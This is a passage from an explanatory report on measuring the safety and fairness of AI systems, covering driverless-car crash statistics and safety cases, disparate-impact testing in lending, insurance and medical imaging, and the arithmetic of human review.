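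*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to driverless cars. To show that its cars cause fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

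If one death occurs during the test, the requirement rises from 3/r to about 4.7/r, or 435 million miles, and with three deaths it rises to about 7.8/r. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years, because the developer would need to observe about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

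The formula works for insurance claims too. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 denials are wrongful, an insurer needs reviewers to check about 3,000 randomly chosen denials and find no errors, which is expensive but possible. The review itself is the least reliable part, because doctors often disagree about the same file. If reviewers recognise only half of the wrongful denials, 3,000 clean reviews show only that the rate is below 2 in 1,000. If 13% of an insurer's denials were wrongful, a rate like the one HHS OIG found in Medicare Advantage, its reviewers should find the first error after about eight files.

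The most important assumption is that neither the software nor the conditions change. After a developer drives 200 million miles and installs new software, the old miles count only if someone can show that the update made nothing worse. Miles on dry streets in Phoenix are also poor evidence about driving in snow in Boston. Someone also has to notice every failure, and the trials have to be independent. A fleet of identical cars can violate independence, since one fault may affect them all on the same foggy morning.

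### Scenarios, simulation and test tracks

Since nobody can wait 12 years for each software version, developers deliberately create dangerous situations to test it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test 14 skills, such as reacting to a car that cuts in, on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system popular with researchers. The types of crash matching those skills made up 63.3% of all reported crashes in 2021 in the Michigan county surrounding the test site.

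For the cut-in test, they took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard a car would have to brake at each combination of distance and relative speed. They set more tests where a car had to brake harder than nearly all human drivers had managed. They ran each test three times in simulation, and a collision in any run meant the system failed that skill.

Autoware failed eight of the 14. It hit no pedestrians in 50 tests at crosswalks, but it collided in 79% of the tests in which a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. A developer who had tested only crosswalks would have missed this danger. Even for crosswalks, the evidence is statistically weak, because by the zero-failure bound, 50 tests without a collision show only that the collision rate in tests of that kind is below about 6%.

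Scenario tests also miss dangers that the tester didn't think of. Liu and colleagues therefore put the Autoware driving software into simulated city traffic where other road users made dangerous moves far more often than in reality. They corrected for this by weighting the results. If a swerve is 1,000 times as common in the simulation as on real roads, a crash that follows it counts as a thousandth of a crash. This method estimates the real crash rate in far fewer miles. They estimated that Autoware would crash about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found that the software stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

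Such estimates depend on how realistic the simulation is. With ordinary simulated drivers, the Michigan simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in real crash data, and a similar mix of crash types. The team had no real data to check the simulation's traffic density or waiting times. The comparison tested how simulated people drive, which a simulation can get right even if its artificial camera images leave out the glare on a wet road.

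Track tests can help here because a tester can stage the same manoeuvre on the track and in simulation and compare what the car does. But track tests are slow and the team had limited resources, so it tested only two skills on the track, using a Tesla Model 3. The car passed both tests.

Another option is to simulate crashes that have already happened. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This gives some evidence about deaths without waiting for them to happen. But the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal a mistake that only a machine would make.

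### Releasing in stages

Developers can gather the remaining evidence on public roads while limiting how many people are at risk. They might start with a safety driver, then remove the driver in one district, and later add more streets, hours and weather. The zero-failure bound indicates what each stage could establish. The first three rates below are the human benchmarks that Waymo uses for the city streets where it operates, and they count vehicles in crashes. The last is the national death rate, which counts people killed.

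| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

A small fleet can thus produce useful evidence about injuries within months. Using it as evidence about deaths means assuming that a car that avoids ordinary crashes also avoids fatal ones. That assumption would be false for a car that is excellent in traffic but can't recognise a person lying in the road.

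### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

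In this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The last figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Waymo plots its 95% confidence intervals on charts, but a rough calculation from its rounded figures, treating the benchmark as exact, gives a reduction of 85% to 99% in serious-injury crashes and 79% to 85% in all injury crashes. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the difference, though a poor benchmark could account for part of it.

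The total distance is almost the same as in Kalra and Paddock's example. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely count as evidence. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths and doesn't report them separately. The total also combines many software versions, so it describes the programme as a whole better than the version now on the road.

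The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, they judged that only 22% of 736 reported incidents were serious enough that a human driver would probably have called the police. That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, 68% below the rate for human drivers. Because there were so few crashes, the uncertainty range for that reduction is about 60% to 76%, which doesn't account for any error in judging which incidents to count.

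Both analyses find fewer crashes than with human drivers, but the size of the reduction can differ a lot. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries. The analyses cover different kinds of crash and different years, but the gap is still a reason not to sum up the car's safety in a single percentage. In Austin, however, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, though from too few miles to mean much.

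No such comparison is possible for Waymo's competitors, because they have to report crashes but not mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. This method can include every company that files reports, but a company could have a reassuring mix and still crash too often.

Critics object to the benchmark. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the average driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data were also on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers, and slower crashes are usually less severe. Waymo answers the first objection by saying it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. This is reasonable because its cars share the road with drunk drivers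 and replace trips by average drivers, but the comparison doesn't show whether the cars drive as well as a careful, sober person.

Insurance data provide a slightly harder benchmark. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. The cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than recent models with newer safety features.

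A low crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A car that passes a school bus when no child is crossing adds nothing to the crash rate.

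### The safety case

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, rather than relying on its crash statistics. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use. An invented safety case for school buses could go as follows.

The developer starts with a claim that someone could prove wrong, such as "On streets in the mapped area, the car illegally passes a stopped school bus in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters." "The car handles school buses safely" is too vague. A regulator may still find a rate of 1 in 1,000 too high.

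The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones. The car has to recognise the bus and its flashing lights, decide to stop, and brake in time. If it fails to recognise the bus, it should at least slow down for any large vehicle that has stopped in the road. With the claim broken down this way, a reviewer can see what each part depends on. If the car identifies large vehicles and school buses with the same camera, for example, a dirty lens would defeat both protections.

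Each of the smaller claims needs evidence. The developer might have 3,000 varied simulated encounters without a failure, 60 track tests that match the simulation, and the brake maker's test results. The simulated encounters support the 1 in 1,000 figure only if they are at least as difficult as real ones.

Finally, the developer states its doubts, for example that the tests included few buses half hidden behind a truck and none at dusk. The developer can then run more tests, or keep the cars away from school routes at dusk until it has. This step is easy to leave out because people dislike listing the weaknesses of a product they want to launch.

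UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, helps developers write and assess safety cases for autonomous vehicles. It lists many hazards and topics to consider and calls for an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark or required number of miles. Liu and colleagues include it among the standards they consider inadequate for driverless cars, partly because those standards assess predetermined scenarios. That criticism applies more to conventional crash tests than to UL 4600, which leaves the developer to choose and defend the scenarios.

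AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the machine-learned parts of a system in more detail. It has six stages, each of which contributes to the safety case. For the model that recognises school buses, the developer would:

1. describe the model's role in the car and the conditions in which it has to work
2. turn the car's safety needs into requirements for the model, such as recognising a bus from 60 metres away
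3. show that the data include enough kinds of bus, weather and light
4. justify how it trained the model and chose between versions
5. test the model against the requirements, with data that the training team hasn't used
6. show that the model still works inside the car, with its real cameras and computer

The second stage is often the hardest. A model can recognise 99.9% of buses in single photographs and still be unsafe if it stops detecting a bus for two seconds while the car approaches it.

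### The UN regulations

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving. There are two because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries with self-certification, such as the United States.

Both take much the same approach. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, test its driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show in a safety case that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. After release, it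 must monitor the vehicles and report problems.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft global regulation, reports that authorities would assess whether a simulation is credible and could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. The performance requirements are qualitative (the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", for example), and no figure defines how much risk is unreasonable.

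UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. This standard is stricter than the benchmark in Waymo's comparison, since a competent driver is presumably sober and awake. It is also harder to measure against, because nobody records how many miles competent drivers cover. A manufacturer would have to rely on models of how an attentive driver reacts, and the authority would have to judge whether those models are demanding enough.

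### NHTSA's case for tests

NHTSA took part in the UN work but plans a different approach for the United States. It wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless vehicles, with objective and repeatable tests for each. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. He hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's current term ends.

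The work is at an early stage. NHTSA had planned to ask for public comments in October 2026, but the request isn't among the recent actions listed in Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (19 November 2026). In June the agency also withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*.

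Morrison's point about certainty is strong, particularly under self-certification. Zoox and NHTSA could not agree on what the equipment standards required, and a disagreement about whether an argument is convincing would be much harder to settle. Two approval authorities could read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions, and a small company can't know in advance how much evidence will be enough. But it can run a published test before it spends money on a fleet and again after every update, and anyone else with a car and a track can repeat the test.

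Safety cases cover more than tests do, because a safety case has to address the whole stated use, including hazards that exist in only one city. A finite list of tests leaves out most of what happens on a road, and Autoware's results at crosswalks and elsewhere show that performance in one competency may reveal little about performance in a similar one. Manufacturers will also tune their cars to a test they know in advance. Testers can vary details such as the pedestrian's speed and starting point, but too much variation would take away the certainty that NHTSA wants.

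But a safety case may be persuasive and wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. A driverless-car company with few crashes and a launch date to meet could easily make the same mistake.

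Tests are vulnerable to cruder deception. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. But a car that behaves differently on the road is easier to detect than a hazard missing from a thousand pages of argument.

It is probably best to require fixed tests for well-known hazards and a safety case for everything else. There is no good reason to accept a written argument that a car responds correctly to stopped school buses when a tester can park one on a track and see what the car does. The UN rules allow this, because authorities can demand demonstrations. NHTSA's plan would have a large gap if it required only the tests.

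### A safety case for claims triage

Suppose a health insurer uses AI to triage requests for more nursing-facility care. The AI can approve another week or send the file to a nurse, and only the nurse can stop payment. Part of the insurer's safety case might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 2% of decisions to stop payment are wrong under the policy's criteria. |
| Argument | The AI can't stop payment. The claim therefore holds if nurses rarely make a wrong decision on the files that the AI sends them. |
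| Evidence | In a year of payment records, no payment stopped without a nurse's decision. Outside doctors, who didn't know the outcome, re-examined 400 randomly chosen stops among other files and found 3 wrong. The 95% upper limit is about 1.9%. |
| Doubts | The doctors may have missed errors. Only 20 of the 400 patients lived in rural areas, so even with no errors among them, the rural rate could be as high as 14%. |
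| Limits | The case lapses if the insurer changes the AI or the criteria, or if a nurse has more than 30 files a day. |

The form imposes discipline that a test report doesn't. An examiner can see that the claim rests on the nurses' judgement and that the evidence covers their final decisions, including any influence the AI had on them. She can also see that the claim is too broad, because doctors haven't checked enough rural files. The insurer should limit it to city patients until they have. The case lapses when the nurses' workload rises, so the insurer can't double that workload and keep citing last year's result.

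However, the upper limit depends on how many of the wrong decisions the doctors recognised. If they recognised only half, the limit would be nearly 4% and the claim would fail. The fragment also omits the hazard of delay. If a file waits four days for a nurse, a patient may have to leave the nursing facility because nobody has agreed to pay, but the records will contain no decision to stop payment. A reviewer would have to know how nursing facilities work to notice the omission.

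A convincing but mistaken safety case is more dangerous in insurance claims than with driverless cars. When a driverless car hits someone, the crash is public evidence against its safety case. Patients who wrongly lose their care may go home without appealing, which leaves the insurer's safety case looking as good as before. The doctors therefore have to keep re-examining files for as long as the AI is in use, and someone other than the insurer has to choose the files.

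It is also unclear what "acceptably safe" should mean for an insurance claim. A regulator can reasonably allow a driverless car on the road if it injures fewer people than human drivers do, even though it will injure some. If the insurer stops payment 5,000 times a year, a 2% error limit permits up to 100 wrong decisions. That may be much better than its staff did before, but each wrongly refused patient has a policy that covers the care, and a low average error rate doesn't justify refusing it to any of them.

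## Testing for unequal results between groups

A low average error rate can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. If 4,500 of the insurer's 5,000 decisions to stop payment concern city patients and 500 concern rural ones, an average error rate of 2% could mean 1% for city patients and 11% for rural ones. The insurer needs separate results for each group to detect this, and someone has to decide which results should be equal.

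### Approval rates, error rates and calibration

A hypothetical example shows why that decision is hard. A lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Its scorecard estimates each applicant's default risk at either 4% or 24%, and the lender approves those at 4%. The estimates are exactly right for both groups, but more applicants in group B have the higher risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
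|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 450 |
| Of these, will default | 24 | 18 |
| Refused | 400 | 550 |
| Of these, would have defaulted | 96 | 132 |
| Default rate if the lender approved everyone | 12% | 15% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 45% |
| Share of good payers refused | 35% | 49% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 20% | 12% |

The scorecard is calibrated for both groups, and the lender applies the same cutoff to everyone. Yet among applicants who would have repaid, the lender refuses about half of those in group B and only about a third of those in group A.

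This follows from the arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that would default, v the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and t the share of defaulters whom the lender refuses. Then:

share of good payers refused = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Here v is 24% in both groups. Since p differs, the lender can refuse the same share of good payers in each group only if t differs. Chouldechova derived this relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A calibrated score can't equalise both kinds of error between groups with different base rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

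The lender could approve another 164 people from group B's riskier band, which would lower the share of good payers refused in group B to 35%, the same as in group A. About 39 of the 164 would default. Group B's approval rate would rise to 61%, slightly above group A's. The lender would then be approving people in group B while refusing people in group A with the same estimated risk. US law generally forbids treating applicants differently because of their race or sex.

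The base rates may reflect past unfairness. If earlier lenders charged group B higher interest, more of its members will have defaulted, and a scorecard can be perfectly calibrated to those defaults.

### The adverse impact ratio

A real lender couldn't fill in the whole table, because it doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid. Fair-lending tests usually start with approval rates, partly because lenders know whom they approved. The adverse impact ratio divides one group's approval rate by that of the most favoured group. In the example it is 45% / 60% = 0.75.

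The customary warning level is 0.8, a rule of thumb that US employment regulators adopted in 1978. A lower ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination. The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. Approving 9 of 20 people in one group and 12 of 20 in the other also gives 0.75, but that gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the same gap would be nearly seven standard errors, which chance is very unlikely to produce. The ratio is also a weak test when a lender approves almost everyone. Approval rates of 95% and 99% give a ratio of 0.96, although the lender refuses one group five times as often as the other.

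The next step is to look for a less discriminatory model of similar accuracy. Developers train many versions of the scorecard, dropping or combining inputs or penalizing large gaps between groups during training. They use data on group membership to compare the versions, but the finished scorecard doesn't take it as an input. The search can succeed because models with nearly the same accuracy often approve different people.

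Suppose a lender's original scorecard has an AUC of 0.780 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.75. One alternative, which ignores how long applicants have lived at their address, has an AUC of 0.778 and a ratio of 0.83. A second has an AUC of 0.740 and a ratio of 0.92. The lender would struggle to justify keeping the original over the first alternative, provided the result holds up on new applications (the best of several hundred versions usually owes some of its performance to chance). The second alternative would mean noticeably more defaults or fewer loans.

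People disagree about how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. The online lender Upstart let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model for discrimination, and by the final report in 2024 the two still disagreed about when a fairer model was accurate enough.

Such a search cannot close every gap. Blattner and Nelson found in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) that credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups in the United States, mainly because their credit files contain less information. Retraining a model on the same files won't add the missing information, though data on rent payments might.

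### The end of the federal effects test

Until July 2026, federal rules gave lenders a legal reason to run this search. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, recognised an "effects test", also called disparate impact. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, published by NCLC, a consumer-law organisation that opposes the change, reproduces the old wording. Under that wording, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal even if nobody intended the harm, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not "reasonably" meet as well by less disparate means.

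The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, has removed the effects test. Its amended rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and states that the Act doesn't provide for one. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral criterion as a proxy. On the CFPB's reading, a lender breaks the Act if it uses postcodes to keep out Black applicants, but not if its scorecard unintentionally has the same effect.

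The CFPB's argument is mainly about wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fair Housing Act covers discriminatory effects, relying heavily on a phrase forbidding people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit law only forbids lenders to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), those words don't refer to effects, and earlier regulators relied solely on the law's legislative history. A 1976 Senate report had invited courts and agencies to look at the effects of a lender's practices, but the CFPB gives the report less weight than the law's text.

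Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. The opponents' best textual argument seems to be that the Supreme Court also read effects liability into section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, whose wording on property loans is close to that of the credit law. The CFPB replies that section 805 has a neighbouring exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without effects liability, and that the credit law has no similar exemption, though it concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption later. Two federal appeals courts have held that the credit law covers effects and two have assumed so, but the CFPB considers their analysis thin.

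The policy disagreement is directly relevant to scorecards. The CFPB is concerned that effects liability encourages lenders to consider race or sex when designing their policies, and discourages new methods that might widen access to credit. Lenders searching for a less discriminatory model do use such data, but only to choose between models. Critics of the CFPB's position answer that intent is hard to prove, particularly with AI. They have a point, because a learned model can combine a dozen innocuous inputs into a close substitute for race without anyone planning or noticing it.

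Nobody has a good estimate of what the change will do. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit office, notes that the CFPB expects the change to lower compliance costs but lacks the data to estimate by how much. The CFPB also acknowledges that the change may make it harder for some consumers to get credit.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued on 27 May 2026 to overturn the rule. Two of the plaintiffs are companies, BLDS and SolasAI, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). BLDS does statistical analysis for lenders and SolasAI develops software, so both may have a commercial interest in the outcome as well as a legal argument. The plaintiffs must also show that they have standing to sue. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) expects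 the advocacy groups to have the most difficulty proving that the rule directly interferes with their core activities.

The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending. Written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the loser is likely to appeal, possibly as far as the Supreme Court, where the CFPB may well win. Courts need not defer to the CFPB's interpretation, so a refused applicant can still bring an effects claim under the Act and ask a judge to reject the new rule.

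### States that keep or add the test

Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, although the federal housing department has proposed to withdraw its own rule on such claims. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, state law now matters more. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator wrote to remind lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also have strong laws on disparate impact.

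Illinois has added an explicit test, effective 1 January 2027. Lending criteria that have a discriminatory effect are unlawful if they are not necessary for a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest, or if a less discriminatory practice could serve it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026) stresses that the lender must prove no such alternative exists. In employment cases under the same law, the person complaining has to identify one.

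The Illinois law doesn't expressly require the alternative to be reasonable or cost-effective. A lender that rejected the scorecard with an AUC of 0.740 might therefore have to convince a court that that scorecard would not adequately serve the lender's interest in avoiding defaults. A lender also can't strictly prove that no better alternative exists, because nobody can train every possible model, so a documented search is probably its best evidence. The law doesn't define "financial institution", so it is unclear how many online lenders the loan provisions cover.

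A lender that uses one scorecard nationwide would be unwise to stop testing, because it still needs the results for Illinois and a future federal administration could restore the old rule.

### Insurance

A 2021 Colorado law, SB 21-169, forbids insurers from using external consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. It covers claims management as well as pricing and underwriting. Its implementing regulation now applies to life insurers, private car insurers and health plans, which must document how they test for unfair discrimination and what they do about the results.

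In September 2023 Colorado also drafted a test in which life insurers would estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from name and address, compare approval rates between groups, and examine individual inputs if a statistically significant gap reached five percentage points. The result can differ from that of the adverse impact ratio. If the gap were statistically significant, approval rates of 95% and 89% would fail the draft test but pass the 0.8 rule. Rates of 10% and 7% would pass the draft test but fail the 0.8 rule. The draft dealt with underwriting, so an insurer could pass it and still treat claimants unequally.

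The best-known American case about insurance claims is *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in December 2022 by Black homeowners in Illinois who allege that State Farm's automated fraud screening subjects Black policyholders to more scrutiny and delay than white ones. Their evidence includes a survey of about 800 Midwestern policyholders, in which Black respondents were 39% more likely to report having to submit extra paperwork. In September 2023 a judge let part of the case continue under the Fair Housing Act. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that State Farm discriminated. The survey alone can't show that an algorithm caused the difference, because staff may also have treated claimants differently.

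Health insurance has better data on unequal denials, though not on whether AI causes them. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) found that the odds of denial were 43% higher for patients in the lowest income group than in the highest. Asian, Black and Hispanic patients also had higher odds than white patients. Many denials came from billing errors, so an insurer might reduce the gap faster by fixing its billing process than by retraining a model.

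The outcome a model is built to predict can by itself create a gap between groups. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a tool that selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. The predictions were well calibrated for cost, but less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Selecting patients by their health instead would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The departure dates that the nursing-facility tool is based on could disadvantage poorer patients in the same way.

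### Radiology

In radiology, tests usually check whether a model misses more disease in some groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often models trained on three public collections, with more than 700,000 chest X-rays in total, labelled sick patients as having nothing wrong. The models made this error more often for women, for patients under 20 and, in the collection that recorded race and insurance, for Black patients and those on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes.

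Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that such gaps don't necessarily come from the models. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, so the comparison would be unreliable if the reports were less accurate for some groups. Different rates of disease can also produce different error rates at a single threshold, as in the loan example. These objections make the cause uncertain, but a hospital would still need to know why a model clears sick Black patients more often than other sick patients.

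In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) corrected performance gaps between groups in chest X-ray models and found that the corrections often failed on images from other hospitals. This suggests that each hospital has to check for these gaps itself.

Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial breast-screening tool on three-dimensional mammograms from 4,855 women without cancer. The odds of a false alarm were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for white women. If the tool flagged 10% of healthy white women, for example, it would flag about 14% of healthy Black women.

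They could measure this because healthy women are plentiful. Missed cancers are much harder to compare. Suppose a tool finds 34 of the 40 cancers in one group, a sensitivity of 0.85. The 95% interval is roughly:

0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 40) = 0.85 ± 0.11

The true sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. The same group would include about 6,600 healthy women, enough to measure a specificity of 95% to within about half a percentage point. Measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points would take nearly 200 cancers.

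The hypothetical small hospital that sees 24 cancers a year would need about 17 years to collect 40 cases from a group that makes up a tenth of its patients. The eight hospitals that pool their cases would need about two years. A report of "no significant difference between groups" from one small hospital is therefore nearly worthless unless it includes the confidence interval.

### Pedestrians

Researchers have found that driving software detects some groups of people less accurately than others. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern reported in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) that standard models detected pedestrians with darker skin less accurately in a large set of American driving images. Li, Chen and colleagues later tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images in *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The detectors missed children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than adults.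 An early version from 2023 also reported a gap of 7.5 points between light and dark skin, but the later abstract gives only the age gap as a main result. The evidence is therefore stronger for children, who are probably harder to detect because they take up less of the image.

Both studies tested research detectors on single camera images, and neither tested a complete driverless car. A robotaxi typically combines cameras with lidar and radar, and has many chances to detect a pedestrian within a few seconds. If a detector misses a child in 30% of images and an adult in 10%, and the misses are independent, it will miss the child in five consecutive images about once in 400 attempts and the adult once in 100,000. But misses are often not independent, since a child half hidden behind a parked car may stay undetected until she steps out.

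No published study appears to have shown that these detection gaps cause differences in crash rates. Federal crash reports on driverless cars don't include a pedestrian's race, and nobody counts how many children the cars pass safely. So few pedestrians have been injured that even perfect records would reveal little about differences between groups. Developers can get better evidence on a test track by sending child-sized and adult-sized dummies across the road in different light and measuring when the car detects them and whether it stops.

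### Who can be sorted into groups

Testing by group requires knowing who belongs to which group, and the organisations with the most data on outcomes don't always have that information. American mortgage lenders must collect data on race, but lenders generally may not ask about it for most other consumer loans. The CFPB has set 1 January 2028 as the compliance date for a separate rule on small-business lending data. In the EU, the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

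Lenders that can't ask applicants their race often estimate it from surnames and neighbourhoods. Some commenters on the CFPB's rule wanted assurance that this practice could continue, partly because other laws still impose effects tests. But errors in the estimates can make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose the true approval rates are 60% for group A and 45% for group B. If 20% of the people classified as group B actually belong to group A, and 5% of those classified as group A belong to group B, the measured rates will be about 59% for group A and 48% for group B. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's rises from 0.75 to 0.81, so the lender would appear to pass a test with a threshold of 0.8.

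Hospitals often record patients' age, sex, race and language, but these records have gaps and mistakes. Insurers usually know a customer's age and address but may have little reliable data on race. Vehicle developers have no records on pedestrians, so they have to label images or choose test dummies themselves.

The adverse impact ratio suits decisions where approval is a benefit and applicants are broadly comparable. It would be a poor test for mammography, where groups with more cancer should have more recalls, and it doesn't apply to driverless cars, which don't approve or reject people. A motor insurer could adapt it by comparing the share of the final repair bill that its first offers cover in different neighbourhoods.

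Comparing error rates works in any sector that can establish the correct answer for enough people in each group. For health claims, the insurer would need to change how it samples files for blind re-review. In the safety case for claims triage, only 20 of the 400 files came from rural patients. Choosing 200 rural and 200 city files would cost the same and give a much clearer comparison, though the insurer would then have to weight the results to get an overall error rate.

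The search for a less discriminatory model may be the lending practice most useful to other fields. A hospital could ask a supplier for results from several versions of a model, or at several thresholds, and choose one that finds more cancers in the group it currently serves worst. It should check the sensitivity for each group as well as the gap between groups, because a supplier can close the gap by missing more cancers in everyone else.

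## Designing human oversight that catches errors

Any AI tool will sometimes be wrong, and the usual safeguard is a person who can overrule it. But that person will also make mistakes, so oversight reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more than they introduce. A signature on a file doesn't show whether they do.

### What a reviewer adds

In a hypothetical example, an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer checks every case, catches 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct outputs. She therefore fixes 200 of the 500 errors but turns 190 of the 9,500 correct outputs into new ones. Her review reduces the total number of errors from 500 to 490, and the error rate from 5% to 4.9%.

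If e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches and w is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns, then:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review helps only if ec is larger than (1 − e)w. When e is 5%, there are 19 correct outputs for every error, so c has to be more than 19 times w. In the example it is 20 times w, which is why the reviewer barely helps. Changing the arrangement can help a lot more:

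| Arrangement | Final error rate |
|---|---|
| No review | 5.0% |
| Reviewer as described | 4.9% |
| She catches 60% of errors | 3.9% |
| She wrongly overturns only 1% of correct outputs | About 4.0% |
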